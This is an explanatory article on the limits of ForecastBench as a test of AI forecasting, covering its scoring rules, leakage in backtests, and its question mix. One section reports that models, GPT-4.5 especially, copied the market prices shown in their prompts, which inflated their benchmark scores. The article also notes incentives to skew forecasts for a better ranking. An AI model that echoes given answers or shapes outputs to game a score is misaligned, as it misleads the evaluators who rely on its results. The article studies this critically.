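# Criticisms and limitations of ForecastBench as a measure of AI forecasting

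## How ForecastBench scores forecasts, and which testing errors it avoids

ForecastBench tests how accurately AI systems predict real events. Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) publishes a new set of yes/no questions, collects probabilities from AI systems, and scores them as the outcomes become known. The public ranking also includes the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, FRI announced that AI had likely reached parity with them, meaning that FRI could not statistically separate the best AI score from theirs. How well the results support that announcement depends on the scoring rule, what forecasters see before they answer, the mix of questions, and when and how the humans made their forecasts.

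FRI built the benchmark because it was dissatisfied with tests that reuse old questions. In *ForecastBench*, the paper that introduced it, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that a fixed set of questions becomes less useful as newer models learn the answers in training, that nobody can be sure when a model's training data ends, and that developers have a financial stake in good results. FRI relaunched the benchmark in October 2025 with most of the scoring it uses now. In the announcement, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger added that forecasting exercises several reasoning skills at once, and that good forecasts are useful in themselves.

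### One round

Each round has 500 questions, 250 of each of two types. (The 2024 design had 1,000, half of them combinations of two simpler questions.)

Software generates the dataset questions by filling in templates with public data. The data come from ACLED, which counts conflicts and protests; FRED and DBnomics, which collect economic and other statistics; Yahoo Finance; and Wikipedia. One question from the round of 28 September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over the previous 360 days. Forecasters see the latest value of the series and can be asked the same question at up to eight horizons: 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and one, three, five and ten years.

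FRI takes its market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, four public platforms where people bet on or estimate future events. One market question in the same September round was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties between 2 June and 30 September 2025. Forecasters give a single probability for each market question. In the main competition, they also see the platform's own probability (the shown price), which some models have copied.

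That price is usually about ten days old, because FRI draws the questions ten days before forecasts are due. Karger and colleagues explain that the gap leaves time to survey human forecasters. AI teams get the questions only at the start of the due date and have 24 hours to answer, which is too little time for anyone to work through the list by hand. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds write in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that FRI publishes the submitted forecasts after a day and starts resolving them after 14. A new entry joins the main ranking after 50 days.

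The 50 days are a compromise. Bastani and colleagues found that they needed about that much data to estimate performance reliably, but the estimates are only relatively reliable. Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst who recomputed the market scores from the benchmark's public code and data, reports in *The Copier Line* (2026) that FRI's own stability analysis found that about 70% of the top quarter on market questions stayed in the top quarter.

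### From a probability to a score

ForecastBench's scoring starts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 on each.

The rule is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% instead would give an expected score of 0.30, which is worse.

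Plain Brier scores work well when all forecasters answer the same questions, but on ForecastBench they don't. The superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024, while GPT-4.5, the best model at the time of the relaunch, came out in February 2025 and shares no questions with them. Under plain Brier scores, a forecaster who got easy questions would look skilled. Since the relaunch, FRI has therefore subtracted an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score.

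For a market question, the difficulty estimate is the market's Brier score, calculated from its probability on the day forecasts were due (the due-date price). Suppose the forecast was 70%, the market price was 60%, and the event happened. The forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09, the market scores 0.4² = 0.16, and the difficulty-adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

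If the event had not happened, the same forecast would have scored 0.49 against the market's 0.36, for an adjusted score of +0.13. If 70% was the right probability, the two cases average out to −0.01, which is minus the square of the ten-point disagreement. The same relation holds for any forecast that matches the true probability. Knowing better than the market by ten points therefore improves the expected score very little per question, and luck on a single question easily outweighs it. A forecaster would need about 340 independent questions like this one before the average advantage was two standard errors from zero.

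The due-date price is more recent than the shown price and slightly more accurate. Over 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found an average Brier score of 0.077 for the due-date price and 0.084 for the shown price. FRI told Dominus that it prefers the due-date price as the reference because entrants in the main competition have tools.

Dataset questions have no associated market, so FRI estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed-effects model. The model treats each Brier score as the sum of a forecaster term, a question term and noise, and fits all the terms together. A question gets a high difficulty estimate if forecasters who do well elsewhere do badly on it. This lets FRI compare two forecasters who answered none of the same questions, provided that other forecasters' answers link them. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters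 was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

FRI then adds the average difficulty of the question pool back to each adjusted score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives the formula. This step returns the scores to the familiar scale, where always answering 50% earns about 0.25, without changing the order of forecasters. FRI then averages the dataset scores and the market scores separately and gives the two averages equal weight, however many questions each contains. In August 2026, the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions counted for as much as their 521 dataset questions.

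FRI tested the adjustment in simulations, where it could compare each ranking with the true order of skill. Dominus gives the results from FRI's technical report as rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. The difficulty-adjusted score reached 0.91, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. Two established alternatives, the Peer Score and the Brier Skill Score, reached 0.81 and 0.78. This is good evidence that adjusting for difficulty is better than not adjusting, though the simulations include only the complications their designers put in.

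Subtracting the market's score is fair only if a forecaster's edge over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions. In 423,396 resolved forecasts, Dominus found that when the market's Brier score rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two thirds of a unit, so answering harder questions makes a forecaster's adjusted score look better than it should. The effect is negligible for the superforecasters, whose adjusted market score moves from −0.0173 to −0.0179 after correcting for their particular questions.

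### The Brier Index

In March 2026 FRI changed the scale on which it publishes all this. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, pointed out that a Brier score is in squared units of probability, which mean little to most readers. Their replacement is

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100,

with the difficulty-adjusted score under the root. Perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. To take the superforecasters' market questions in August 2026, the adjusted score of −0.0173 plus the average difficulty of 0.0769 makes 0.0596; the root of that is 0.244, and the index is 75.6. This does not mean that they got 75.6% of the questions right. A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side every time and has an index of 51.

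FRI averages the Brier scores for dataset and market questions before taking the square root, so the two halves have equal weight in the Brier score but not quite in the index that readers see. In the ranking of 20 April 2026, which Murphy reproduces, the superforecasters scored 63.9 on dataset questions and 80.3 on market questions. Their overall score was 70.9, below the midpoint of 72.1, because squaring gives more weight to the larger errors on dataset questions. At those levels, one extra index point on dataset questions raises the overall score nearly twice as much as one extra point on market questions.

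Kučinskas and colleagues also wrote that the index is strictly proper, like the Brier score, because it preserves the order of scores. A reader objected in the comments that preserving the order isn't enough. With a single question, the index is 100 minus the distance between forecast and outcome in percentage points. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening therefore expects an index of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 if they forecast 70%, but 70 if they forecast 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error and published an addendum.

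The mistake has a limited effect because FRI applies the root to an average over many questions, and the reward for exaggerating shrinks toward zero as the number of questions grows. Murphy describes the index as converging to properness. On any one set of scores, the index also ranks forecasters in the same order as the underlying Brier scores, so the correction did not change the ranking.

A more practical problem is that index values from different dates are not comparable, even for the same forecaster. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 on 9 April 2026 to 75.6 on 10 August, although their forecasts and their adjusted score of −0.0173 had not changed. Dominus shows that the index fell because the average difficulty that FRI adds back rose by 37% as more questions resolved.

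### Three leaderboards

FRI publishes three rankings, which commentators have mixed up. The main one, the Tournament leaderboard, includes the superforecasters and lets entrants use search, other tools, ensembles of several models and the market prices they are shown. The Baseline leaderboard tracks what models can do by themselves, without tools or market prices. For this leaderboard, FRI uses the fixed-effects model to estimate the difficulty of market questions as well, reasoning that a model without tools shouldn't have to measure up to a live market. FRI told Dominus that it plans to retire the Baseline leaderboard.

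The Preliminary leaderboard ranks new entries on resolved dataset questions alone until they have enough history for the Tournament leaderboard. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* warned against reading much into these rankings. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but its example is fair. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the Preliminary leaderboard, but by mid-April, after more questions had resolved, only one still did.

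### What goes wrong in tests on the past

Most researchers avoid waiting weeks or years for questions to resolve by running a backtest. They take events that have already happened and try to limit the forecaster to information from before them. For example, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), which reports its results as a Brier Index, poses its questions at past dates to avoid the wait.

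*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives the fullest account of the risks. It divides the problems into two groups. The first is temporal leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster and makes the score wrong. In the second, the score is correct but a poor guide to forecasting ability in general, because models may be copying human forecasts or the questions may be concentrated on a few topics.

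A benchmark can also reward bold bets. Many questions about one period depend on the same event, such as an election, so a forecaster who treats one result as certain will do either very well or very badly. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a series of coins that all have the same two-to-one bias, with even odds that it favours heads or tails. The honest forecast for each toss is 50%, but over a long series it will almost always lose to a forecaster who bet on the right bias. They don't know whether current AI systems gain from anything like this. ForecastBench's fortnightly rounds should reduce the effect of such luck for an entry that takes part in many of them, but less so for one that has taken part in only two or three.

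Temporal leakage takes several forms, one of which requires no leaked document. Suppose a 2025 backtest includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, since the answer is already known to be no. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster that knows it is being tested in 2025 on resolved questions can rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health. Similarly, if "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" comes from a set of questions that had all resolved by January 2024, the answer must be "yes", because a "no" could not be established until 2036.

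Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in a 2025 dataset by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues were trivial given the date by which they had resolved. The problem is worse in datasets that language models write from old news articles. Newspapers report what happened, so a reader can guess the answer to a question about whether somebody will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. On one such dataset of four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, a small language model from 2021 reached up to 80% after some training on similar questions, without reading any news.

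Search engines are a more familiar way for later information to leak into a test. Google and other engines let users restrict results by date, but pages can change while keeping the same date stamp, and their sidebars and comments can carry later news. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize of that October. Filters can catch such pages but can't do much about ranking, because search engines use newer data to rank old pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

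A model's training data may also contain the answers. To avoid this, backtesters use questions from after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its developer says the training data ends. But developers publish that date to tell users when answers become unreliable, not as a guarantee that the model has no later information. GPT-4o normally responded that it had no information about events after October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly gave 15 November as the date of that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They admit that this could have been a guess, because the press had already discussed a visit in October. The safe limit is the model's release date, but new models come out so quickly that this leaves few resolved questions to test on.

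### What a live test fixes

ForecastBench avoids nearly all of this by collecting forecasts before the answers exist. A search engine can't return a page about something that hasn't happened, and it doesn't matter when training stopped as long as the forecast is already in FRI's hands. Nor can FRI pick questions by whether they have resolved. Paleka and colleagues credit the benchmark with fewer obvious leaks than other attempts, and recommend that future tests also use events as recent as possible. (They are careful about the other side of the ledger too, and say they have no proof that fixing the leaks would have lowered the scores in earlier work.)

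A small part of the Queen Elizabeth problem remains in the scoring. The Tournament leaderboard counts only questions that have resolved so far. One market question in the September 2025 round was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030, and until the deadline it will normally be scored only if the answer is yes. A forecaster who cared more about next year's ranking than the final one would have a small reason to lean towards "yes" on such questions. This effect is much weaker than that of a leaked answer, and it shrinks as deadlines pass.

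The larger gap in this protection appears when other people reuse the questions. FRI publishes its old question sets, which makes them convenient for the kind of backtest that ForecastBench was meant to replace. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on one forecasting system, uses them, and so does Murphy, whose agent scored higher than the leading Tournament entries on 400 questions from two rounds in late 2025. These results are associated with ForecastBench but lack its guarantee that the forecasts were made before the outcomes were known.

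Murphy took unusual care to keep later information out of the backtest. The search engine filtered results by date, a language model discarded pages that seemed to contain later information, the data tools stopped at the forecast date, and the agent could not open the pages where questions resolve. A different model checked 2,272 search results from one of the rounds and classified 341 as containing later information. The filter had caught 320 of them. The remaining 21 made up only 1.5% of what the agent read, but they affected 14 of the 76 questions for which it had searched the web, or 18%, and a single page can reveal an answer. Murphy did not measure how much those pages changed the forecasts, and accepts that the backtest does not show how well the agent would do on live questions.

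## Market prices in the prompt: forecasting or copying?

Forecasters in a live test can't look up the outcomes, but they may still see other people's forecasts. FRI supplies these forecasts for market questions in the main competition. A model that can see the crowd's forecast can match the crowd by repeating it, so the claim that AI matches human forecasters on such questions may be circular. Paleka and colleagues call this problem piggybacking. Leaving the market price out of the prompt doesn't fully solve it, because a model may find the price in search results or have seen it in its training data. For example, Manifold users have been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their bets. A model trained on web pages from after that date could have picked up their odds.

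Paleka and colleagues also correctly objected that FRI scored ForecastBench's unresolved market questions against the crowd's forecast, so a system that looked up the price would get a near-perfect score on them. Karger and colleagues described the rule in a conference talk in April 2025, saying that the crowd's probability stood in for the outcome until a market question resolved. Someone who copied a price of 30% that later drifted to 35% would have a Brier score of 0.05² = 0.0025 until the question resolved. Against real outcomes, even a perfectly calibrated 30% forecast has an expected score of 0.21.

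FRI has since dropped the rule, most likely at the October 2025 relaunch, because the difficulty adjustment it introduced then requires the market's error, which can't be calculated until the outcome is known. The criticism therefore applies to the early rankings but not to the July 2026 parity announcement.

### GPT-4.5 and the Baseline leaderboard

Copying the market price shown in the prompt can improve a model's score even when FRI scores forecasts against real outcomes. An early sign of this was that all ten leading entries in the AI-only ranking that Karger and colleagues presented had the price in their prompts.

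FRI documented the copying at the relaunch. GPT-4.5 was the best AI system on market questions, even though several newer models had joined the benchmark since its release. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The median difference was half a percentage point, and on 26 of 122 questions GPT-4.5 had submitted the exact price. The exact matches are stronger evidence of copying, since a model that worked out its own probabilities would seldom match the market's number on a fifth of the questions. Other models copied too. Bastani and colleagues called copying a shortcut that works because markets are accurate but reveals little about what a model can do. They added that a model with search could copy more effectively by submitting the current price.

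FRI responded with the Baseline leaderboard, where models get neither tools nor market prices. The best models' scores on market questions improved there by 0.036 Brier points a year, compared with 0.015 when FRI showed them the price. Some of that difference is expected, because models without the price start further behind and have more room to improve. But it also fits the idea that showing the price hides progress, because a weak model and a strong one will get similar scores if both rely on the same price.

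Bastani and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the separation between the two leaderboards may not last, because as models become more capable, they could search for information unprompted and find the relevant market. Nothing prevents this on the Tournament leaderboard now, since Bastani and colleagues tell entrants to prompt their models with whatever information they choose.

The Baseline leaderboard may not last either. Dominus is the only source for the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) plan to retire it. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) lists three coming changes: a new superforecaster round, updated dataset questions and a new type of question about quantiles. The list doesn't mention the Baseline leaderboard. If FRI does retire it, no public ranking will require models to answer market questions without a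 price.

The July announcement doesn't mention the GPT-4.5 result either. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published in reply later that month, objected that whether the top systems forecast independently or just aggregate market prices "remains entirely unexplored", though outsiders have since studied it a little.

### What a copier would score

Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score on market questions by submitting the shown price unchanged, and called the result the copier line. In August 2026 it stood at 70.93 on the Brier Index. For comparison:

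| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| FRI's own model runs, without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| FRI's own model runs, with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the shown price | 70.93 |
| Copying the due-date price | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system, the highest-ranked AI | 76.6 |

The first two rows come from a controlled experiment in which FRI runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without. Adding the price improved 29 of 30 runs, with a median gain of nearly 16 points. Without the price, the models did barely better than someone who always answers 50%. With it, they still did worse than if they had copied it. *AIA Forecaster* makes the same comparison with the price for the July 2024 round, where the best AI entry overall had a Brier score of 0.109 on market questions, worse than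 the price's 0.096. The models were using the price in their prompts, but their changes to it made the forecasts less accurate.

Dominus then compared 527 sets of forecasts, each covering at least 50 resolved questions, with the market. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 sets scored significantly worse than the market price, which Dominus says the forecasters had been given, and none scored significantly better.

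That description overstates what the test shows. The test appears to use the difficulty-adjusted score, which relies on the due-date price, and FRI doesn't show that price to anyone. The due-date price is slightly more accurate than the price FRI does show, so an entry that copied the shown price perfectly would score slightly worse than "the market". With enough questions, the test would count that entry among the 442. The 527 also seem to include FRI's runs without a market price in the prompt, since the leaderboard has only 273 entries and Dominus worked from FRI's full files of forecasts.

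The test supports the claim that most entries did worse than the market on the due date. That is a fair standard for entrants with search tools, who could have looked up the price. A simpler count is a better guide to the narrower claim about the price in the prompt. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 score at or below the copier line, and 239 score at or below the due-date price. So 35 entries did better than copying the price FRI gave them but did not beat the newer one. These counts compare scores without allowing for luck.

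The finding that nobody beat the market is affected in the opposite direction, because the newer price is harder to beat. Two forecasters came close. Cassi's system was ahead of the due-date price by 0.022 Brier points (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters were ahead of it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction for multiple tests, because other people had named them before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom FRI chose as the human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because FRI singled it out in July for its high score on market questions, and Dominus tested largely the same questions.

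None of this proves that any particular entry copied market prices. Among the top 30 entries, one anonymous system was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67% of its forecasts, and another on 58%. But their developers haven't published their prompts, and Dominus cautions that you can't tell how a forecaster arrived at a number from its closeness to a market price. Two good forecasters will often agree, especially when many of the questions are nearly settled.

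The superforecasters were also given the market price, which accompanied all 90 market questions in their July 2024 survey. Some of them used it openly. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Using the price is sensible for both people and AI, but for the benchmark it matters whether a forecaster adds anything to it.

### Subtracting the market's score

Paleka and colleagues propose that benchmarks measure how much better a forecaster does than the crowd. They point out that human forecasters can usually see the crowd's forecast too, but have an incentive to beat it. If a benchmark scored only the improvement over the crowd, it could give every forecaster the market price.

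For market questions, FRI's difficulty adjustment already does more or less this, and it has a limitation that takes two lines to show. Let M, A and B be the average Brier scores of the market and of two forecasters who answered the same questions. Since lower scores are better,

edge of A = M − A, edge of B = M − B

edge of A − edge of B = (M − A) − (M − B) = B − A.

Ranking models by how far their Brier scores beat the market's on the same questions gives the same order and the same gaps as ranking them by Brier score alone, because the market's score cancels out when two models are compared. A model that did well by copying the market therefore keeps its rank.

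The point comes from *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by Vaticinus Research, which also develops forecasting systems. Vaticinus checked 25 ForecastBench rounds and found that the two rankings were identical in every one. In the July 2024 round, the market price beat all 130 AI configurations. A ranking by edge would have put GPT-4o with the price in its prompt first, and 14 of the top 15 configurations also had the price.

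Subtracting the market's score is still useful. It gives a forecaster who copies the market a score of roughly zero, and it changes the ranking when forecasters have answered different questions. But it can't distinguish a forecaster who reasoned their way to the market's number from one who read it.

### What a forecast adds to the price

Vaticinus therefore measured something else: how much a forecast improves a prediction that already uses the price. The method fits two statistical models to the outcomes. The first predicts each outcome from the market price alone, and the second uses the price and the forecast together. If LL is the log-likelihood, which measures how much probability a model gave to what actually happened, the forecast's contribution over N questions is

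ΔLL = [LL(price and forecast) − LL(price alone)] / N.

A forecaster that copies the market price contributes nothing by this measure, because its forecast gives the second model no new information. A forecaster with a worse Brier score than the market can still contribute a lot if its errors differ from the market's.

Contributions are measured in nats. A contribution of 0.09 nats means that the combined prediction assigns the actual outcome about 9% more probability on average than the price alone does, for example 66% instead of 60%. A contribution of 0.001 nats would raise that 60% to 60.06%.

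Adding a second input always improves the fit to past data slightly, even if the input is random numbers. The expected gain from pure noise is 1/(2N) nats, where N is the number of questions, or 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.018 for 28. Vaticinus subtracted this gain from every result.

After this correction, the AI models that FRI runs itself contributed about 0.001 nats across 370,972 forecasts between July 2024 and May 2026. Newer models contributed no more than older ones, and if anything slightly less. Contributions were close to zero whether or not a model was shown the price. In the July 2024 round, 23 superforecasters contributed an average of 0.09 nats.

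The models' result is based on a lot of data, but the human figure comes from 56 questions in a single round. When Vaticinus scored both groups on those 56 questions, the gap was 0.087 nats, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177, so the true gap could be close to zero or very large.

The superforecasters also had access to newer information than a plain model without search, because they could read the news during the ten days between the shown price and the due date. The market price evidently improved a good deal in that time. Vaticinus, which seems to have used the shown price, puts the market's Brier score on the 56 questions at 0.131, while Dominus, using the due-date price on 57 questions from the same round, gets 0.100. The superforecasters' median beat the market by 0.044 Brier points by Vaticinus's figures, but by only 0.017 by Dominus's. Newer information, rather than better judgment,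 probably accounts for some of the 0.09 nats.

The biggest limitation for judging today's leaderboard is that nearly all the models in the analysis were plain, while the top Tournament entries can search the web. Vaticinus looked separately at outside entries with research tools and found a higher average of 0.004 nats, but this fell to about zero when the single best round was left out. The measure also works only for large groups of forecasts, so it could not replace the present ranking. When Vaticinus split the questions in half and ranked individual models on each half, the two rankings had almost nothing in common (a reliability of 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score).

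*AIA Forecaster* (November 2025), a paper from the investment firm Bridgewater, provides the best evidence that an AI system can add to the market price. The researchers built a system that combines several searching agents, blocked it from the main prediction market sites, and tested it on 76 market questions from ForecastBench's July 2024 round. Without the price, the system had a Brier score of 0.085, better than the price alone at 0.096. With the price, it reached 0.075. Without search, the same approach did worse than the price even when the price was in its prompt. The lack of search may mostly explain why Vaticinus found that plain models added so little to the market price, which already reflects recent news that those models can't read.

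The Bridgewater comparison was a backtest, so leakage is a risk, and it used only 76 questions. Some of those questions may also have been scored against crowd forecasts instead of actual outcomes. The superforecasters' score in the comparison, 0.074, is the same as in the table that Karger and colleagues showed in April 2025, when FRI still scored unresolved questions against the crowd.

The researchers also built a harder test from 322 heavily traded markets, with forecasts at five dates for each. The market did better on this test, scoring 0.111 to the system's 0.126. But a weighted average that gave the system about a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone. The 95% interval for that weight ran from 12% to 47%, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price lacked. An AI forecaster can therefore lose to the market and still be worth consulting, which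 a ranking by Brier score can't show.

A *Financial Times* test from July 2026 was less favourable to AI. It compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market but didn't beat it, and the AI's explanation for its April 2026 forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The superforecasters did better than both in September 2025, when they put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, compared with the low 90s for the market and below 90% for the AI. Good Judgment has an interest in this result, but its *Featured > Alternative data* page also quotes an earlier *Financial Times* analysis that found superforecasters 30% more accurate than futures markets on the Fed in 2024–2025.

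The test is small because the Fed sets rates only eight times a year, so there had been about fourteen decisions. Being right at 100% instead of 92% also improves a Brier score by only 0.0064. Good Judgment also argues that an AI anchored to market trackers can't resist a market's overreaction, because it moves with the market. That is plausible, but developers can withhold the prices. Bridgewater's system had no access to prices when its developers ran it on live markets in August 2025. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111, but the sample is too small to show which was more accurate.

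## How the mix of questions and short horizons shape the score

Dataset questions, the other half of each round, have no market price to copy. The main criticism of them is that they cover a narrow range of subjects. Paleka and colleagues took their evidence from a breakdown of the question bank, the pool from which FRI draws each round, that Karger and colleagues published with the 2024 design:

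| Source | Questions in the 2024 bank | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 3,220 | Riots, protests and other conflict events, by country |
| Polymarket | 914 | Sports (about half), politics, economics |
| Metaculus | 722 | Mixed, with science and technology the largest group |
| Yahoo Finance | 509 | Share prices |
| Wikipedia | 428 | Vaccines, chess ratings, swimming records |
| Manifold | 372 | Mixed |
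| FRED | 166 | Interest rates and other economic series |
| DBnomics | 52 | Temperatures at French weather stations |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | 19 | Mixed |

ACLED supplied half of the question bank, and each dataset source uses only a few templates. One Wikipedia template is "According to Wikipedia, will a vaccine have been developed for {id} by {resolution_date}?" Software fills in the disease and the date. ACLED has two templates. One produced the question about riots in the Philippines, and the other is whether a country will have more than ten times its recent average number of events. Every Yahoo question is whether a share will close higher on a later date than on the day forecasts are due. Paleka and colleagues concluded that much of ForecastBench measures how well models predict a few specific time series rather than general judgment about events.

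ACLED makes up a smaller share of the test than of the question bank, because FRI draws an equal number of questions from each source and then spreads them across the subjects within that source. If current rounds follow the same rule, each of the five dataset sources supplies about 50 of the 250 dataset questions, and ACLED makes up a tenth of the whole round. The rule also gives the smallest sources a larger share of the test than of the bank, so temperatures at French weather stations would count for as much as conflict in all the countries ACLED covers. Karger and colleagues wrote that they were adding datasets to balance the subjects.

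Sampling more evenly doesn't change the skill that dataset questions test. To estimate whether riots in a country will exceed their recent average, a forecaster can download the series, count how often that happened in the past, and adjust for the latest trend. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute agreed that language models are well suited to this kind of work, and called market questions in some ways a better test of human-like skill. Good Judgment added that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because meteorological models already do that. On such questions, a statistical model of each series would be a more informative comparison than a panel of people.

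Some market questions also depend heavily on data. Good Judgment called two of FRI's own examples "dataset questions in market clothing": whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases can settle both questions afterwards, but they don't necessarily help anyone predict the answers. Temperature records help a lot with the July question, especially late in the month. Goal tallies help less with the World Cup question because injuries, team selection and how far each team advances also matter. The two types of question overlap, but market questions still leave more to judgment.

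### Questions with little room for skill

According to Dominus, about half of market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100% when forecasters see them, so they are nearly settled. If a price of 5% is right, its expected Brier score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and even someone who knew the outcome could improve on it by only that much on average. At 2%, the maximum average gain is about 0.02. Most of the differences between good forecasters must therefore come from the other half of the questions.

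The share of near-certain questions affects weak forecasters' scores more than the leaders' scores. The average forecaster in Dominus's data did 0.035 Brier points better relative to the market on the least certain questions than on the most certain ones. Among the 90 entries that beat the market or were statistically tied with it, the difference was 0.013.

Paleka and colleagues give an example of how the Brier score treats a mix of uncertain and rare events. Suppose a test has 50 questions with a base rate of 50%, meaning that half of such events happen, and 50 with a base rate of 5%. Someone who knows only the base rates expects 0.25 on the first group and 0.0475 on the second, or 0.149 overall. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips gets

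(0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125.

A forecaster who has no insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips gets

(0.15 + 0.0475) / 2 ≈ 0.10.

The second forecaster wins easily. Getting to 0.15 on the coin flips takes real skill, equivalent to sorting them into events with an 82% chance and events with an 18% chance. But sorting them into 72% and 28% would be enough to match a forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events.

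FRI's difficulty adjustment doesn't change this, because it subtracts the same amount from both forecasters' scores on each question. Whether this is a fault depends on what the forecasts are for. A government worried about wars and pandemics would probably prefer the first forecaster. Paleka and colleagues recommend also reporting the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The two forecasters would nearly tie on that score, with average penalties of 0.35 and 0.34.

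Giving the two question types equal weight also makes the score sensitive to single market questions. Each of the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions counts for about nine times as much as one of their 521 dataset results. Suppose they forecast 10% on a market question where the price was 30%. Their score on that question is 0.08 better than the market's if the event doesn't happen and 0.32 worse if it does. Whether that one event happens changes their average on market questions by 0.007, and their entire lead over the market is 0.017. Counting every result equally instead would make dataset questions 90% of the score.

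The 521 dataset results also provide less evidence than 521 independent results would, because they come from a little over 100 separate questions, each with related answers for up to five dates. For example, if a share price moves at random, "higher after 90 days" and "higher after 180 days" have the same answer three times out of four.

The mix can also affect who ranks first, because forecasters may be good at different subjects. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four language models without web search on 25 questions in each of six subjects. The models picked the right outcome on 84–88% of the geopolitics questions but only 40–56% of the finance questions. GPT-5 was the best on finance and the worst on entertainment. With 25 questions per subject, a difference of three or four answers could be luck, and the geopolitics questions may have been easier.

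ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment is meant to account for some subjects being easier than others, but its model for dataset questions has a single skill term for each forecaster, so it can't account for a forecaster being better at some subjects than others. A forecaster who is good at predicting conflict counts and poor at predicting share prices would move up or down the ranking if FRI changed the proportion of questions from each source.

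FRI addresses this problem by publishing separate scores for dataset and market questions. These were useful at the October 2025 relaunch, when Bastani and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 was the leading AI on dataset questions and GPT-4.5, which copied market prices, led on market questions. A reader who cares mostly about one-off events can ignore the dataset scores, although the separate scores don't show differences between subjects within each type.

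### Most results come from the first few weeks

Forecasters answer dataset questions for dates from a week to ten years ahead, but FRI ranks new entries long before most of those dates. An entry that appears on the Preliminary leaderboard after about ten days can have results only for the seven-day horizon. At 50 days, when it joins the Tournament leaderboard, its first round has only seven- and 30-day results. If it took part every two weeks, it has entered four rounds by then and has at most four sets of seven-day results and two of 30-day results. Even after a year in every round, about 60% of its sets of results would be for seven or 30 days.

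There are no three-year results yet, as the first are due on 21 July 2027, three years after the first round. Karger and colleagues wrote that their grant would maintain the benchmark until at least mid-2027. The superforecasters' dataset score already includes results for 90 days, 180 days and a year. The difficulty adjustment can allow for those questions being harder or easier, but it can't show how a new AI entry would do on them.

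Questions with longer horizons aren't always harder. One question in the 2024 bank was whether the average temperature at Abbeville, in northern France, would be higher on various dates than on 21 July. For 28 July, a weather forecast helps. For 17 January, the answer is almost certainly no, because the question compares winter with summer. For 21 July of the following year, the answer depends mainly on whether the original 21 July was warm for the season. The same template therefore tests different things at different horizons, and the published dataset score combines them. The main tables in Karger and colleagues' paper pool the results from seven to 180 days, and the July 2026 announcement gives no scores by horizon.

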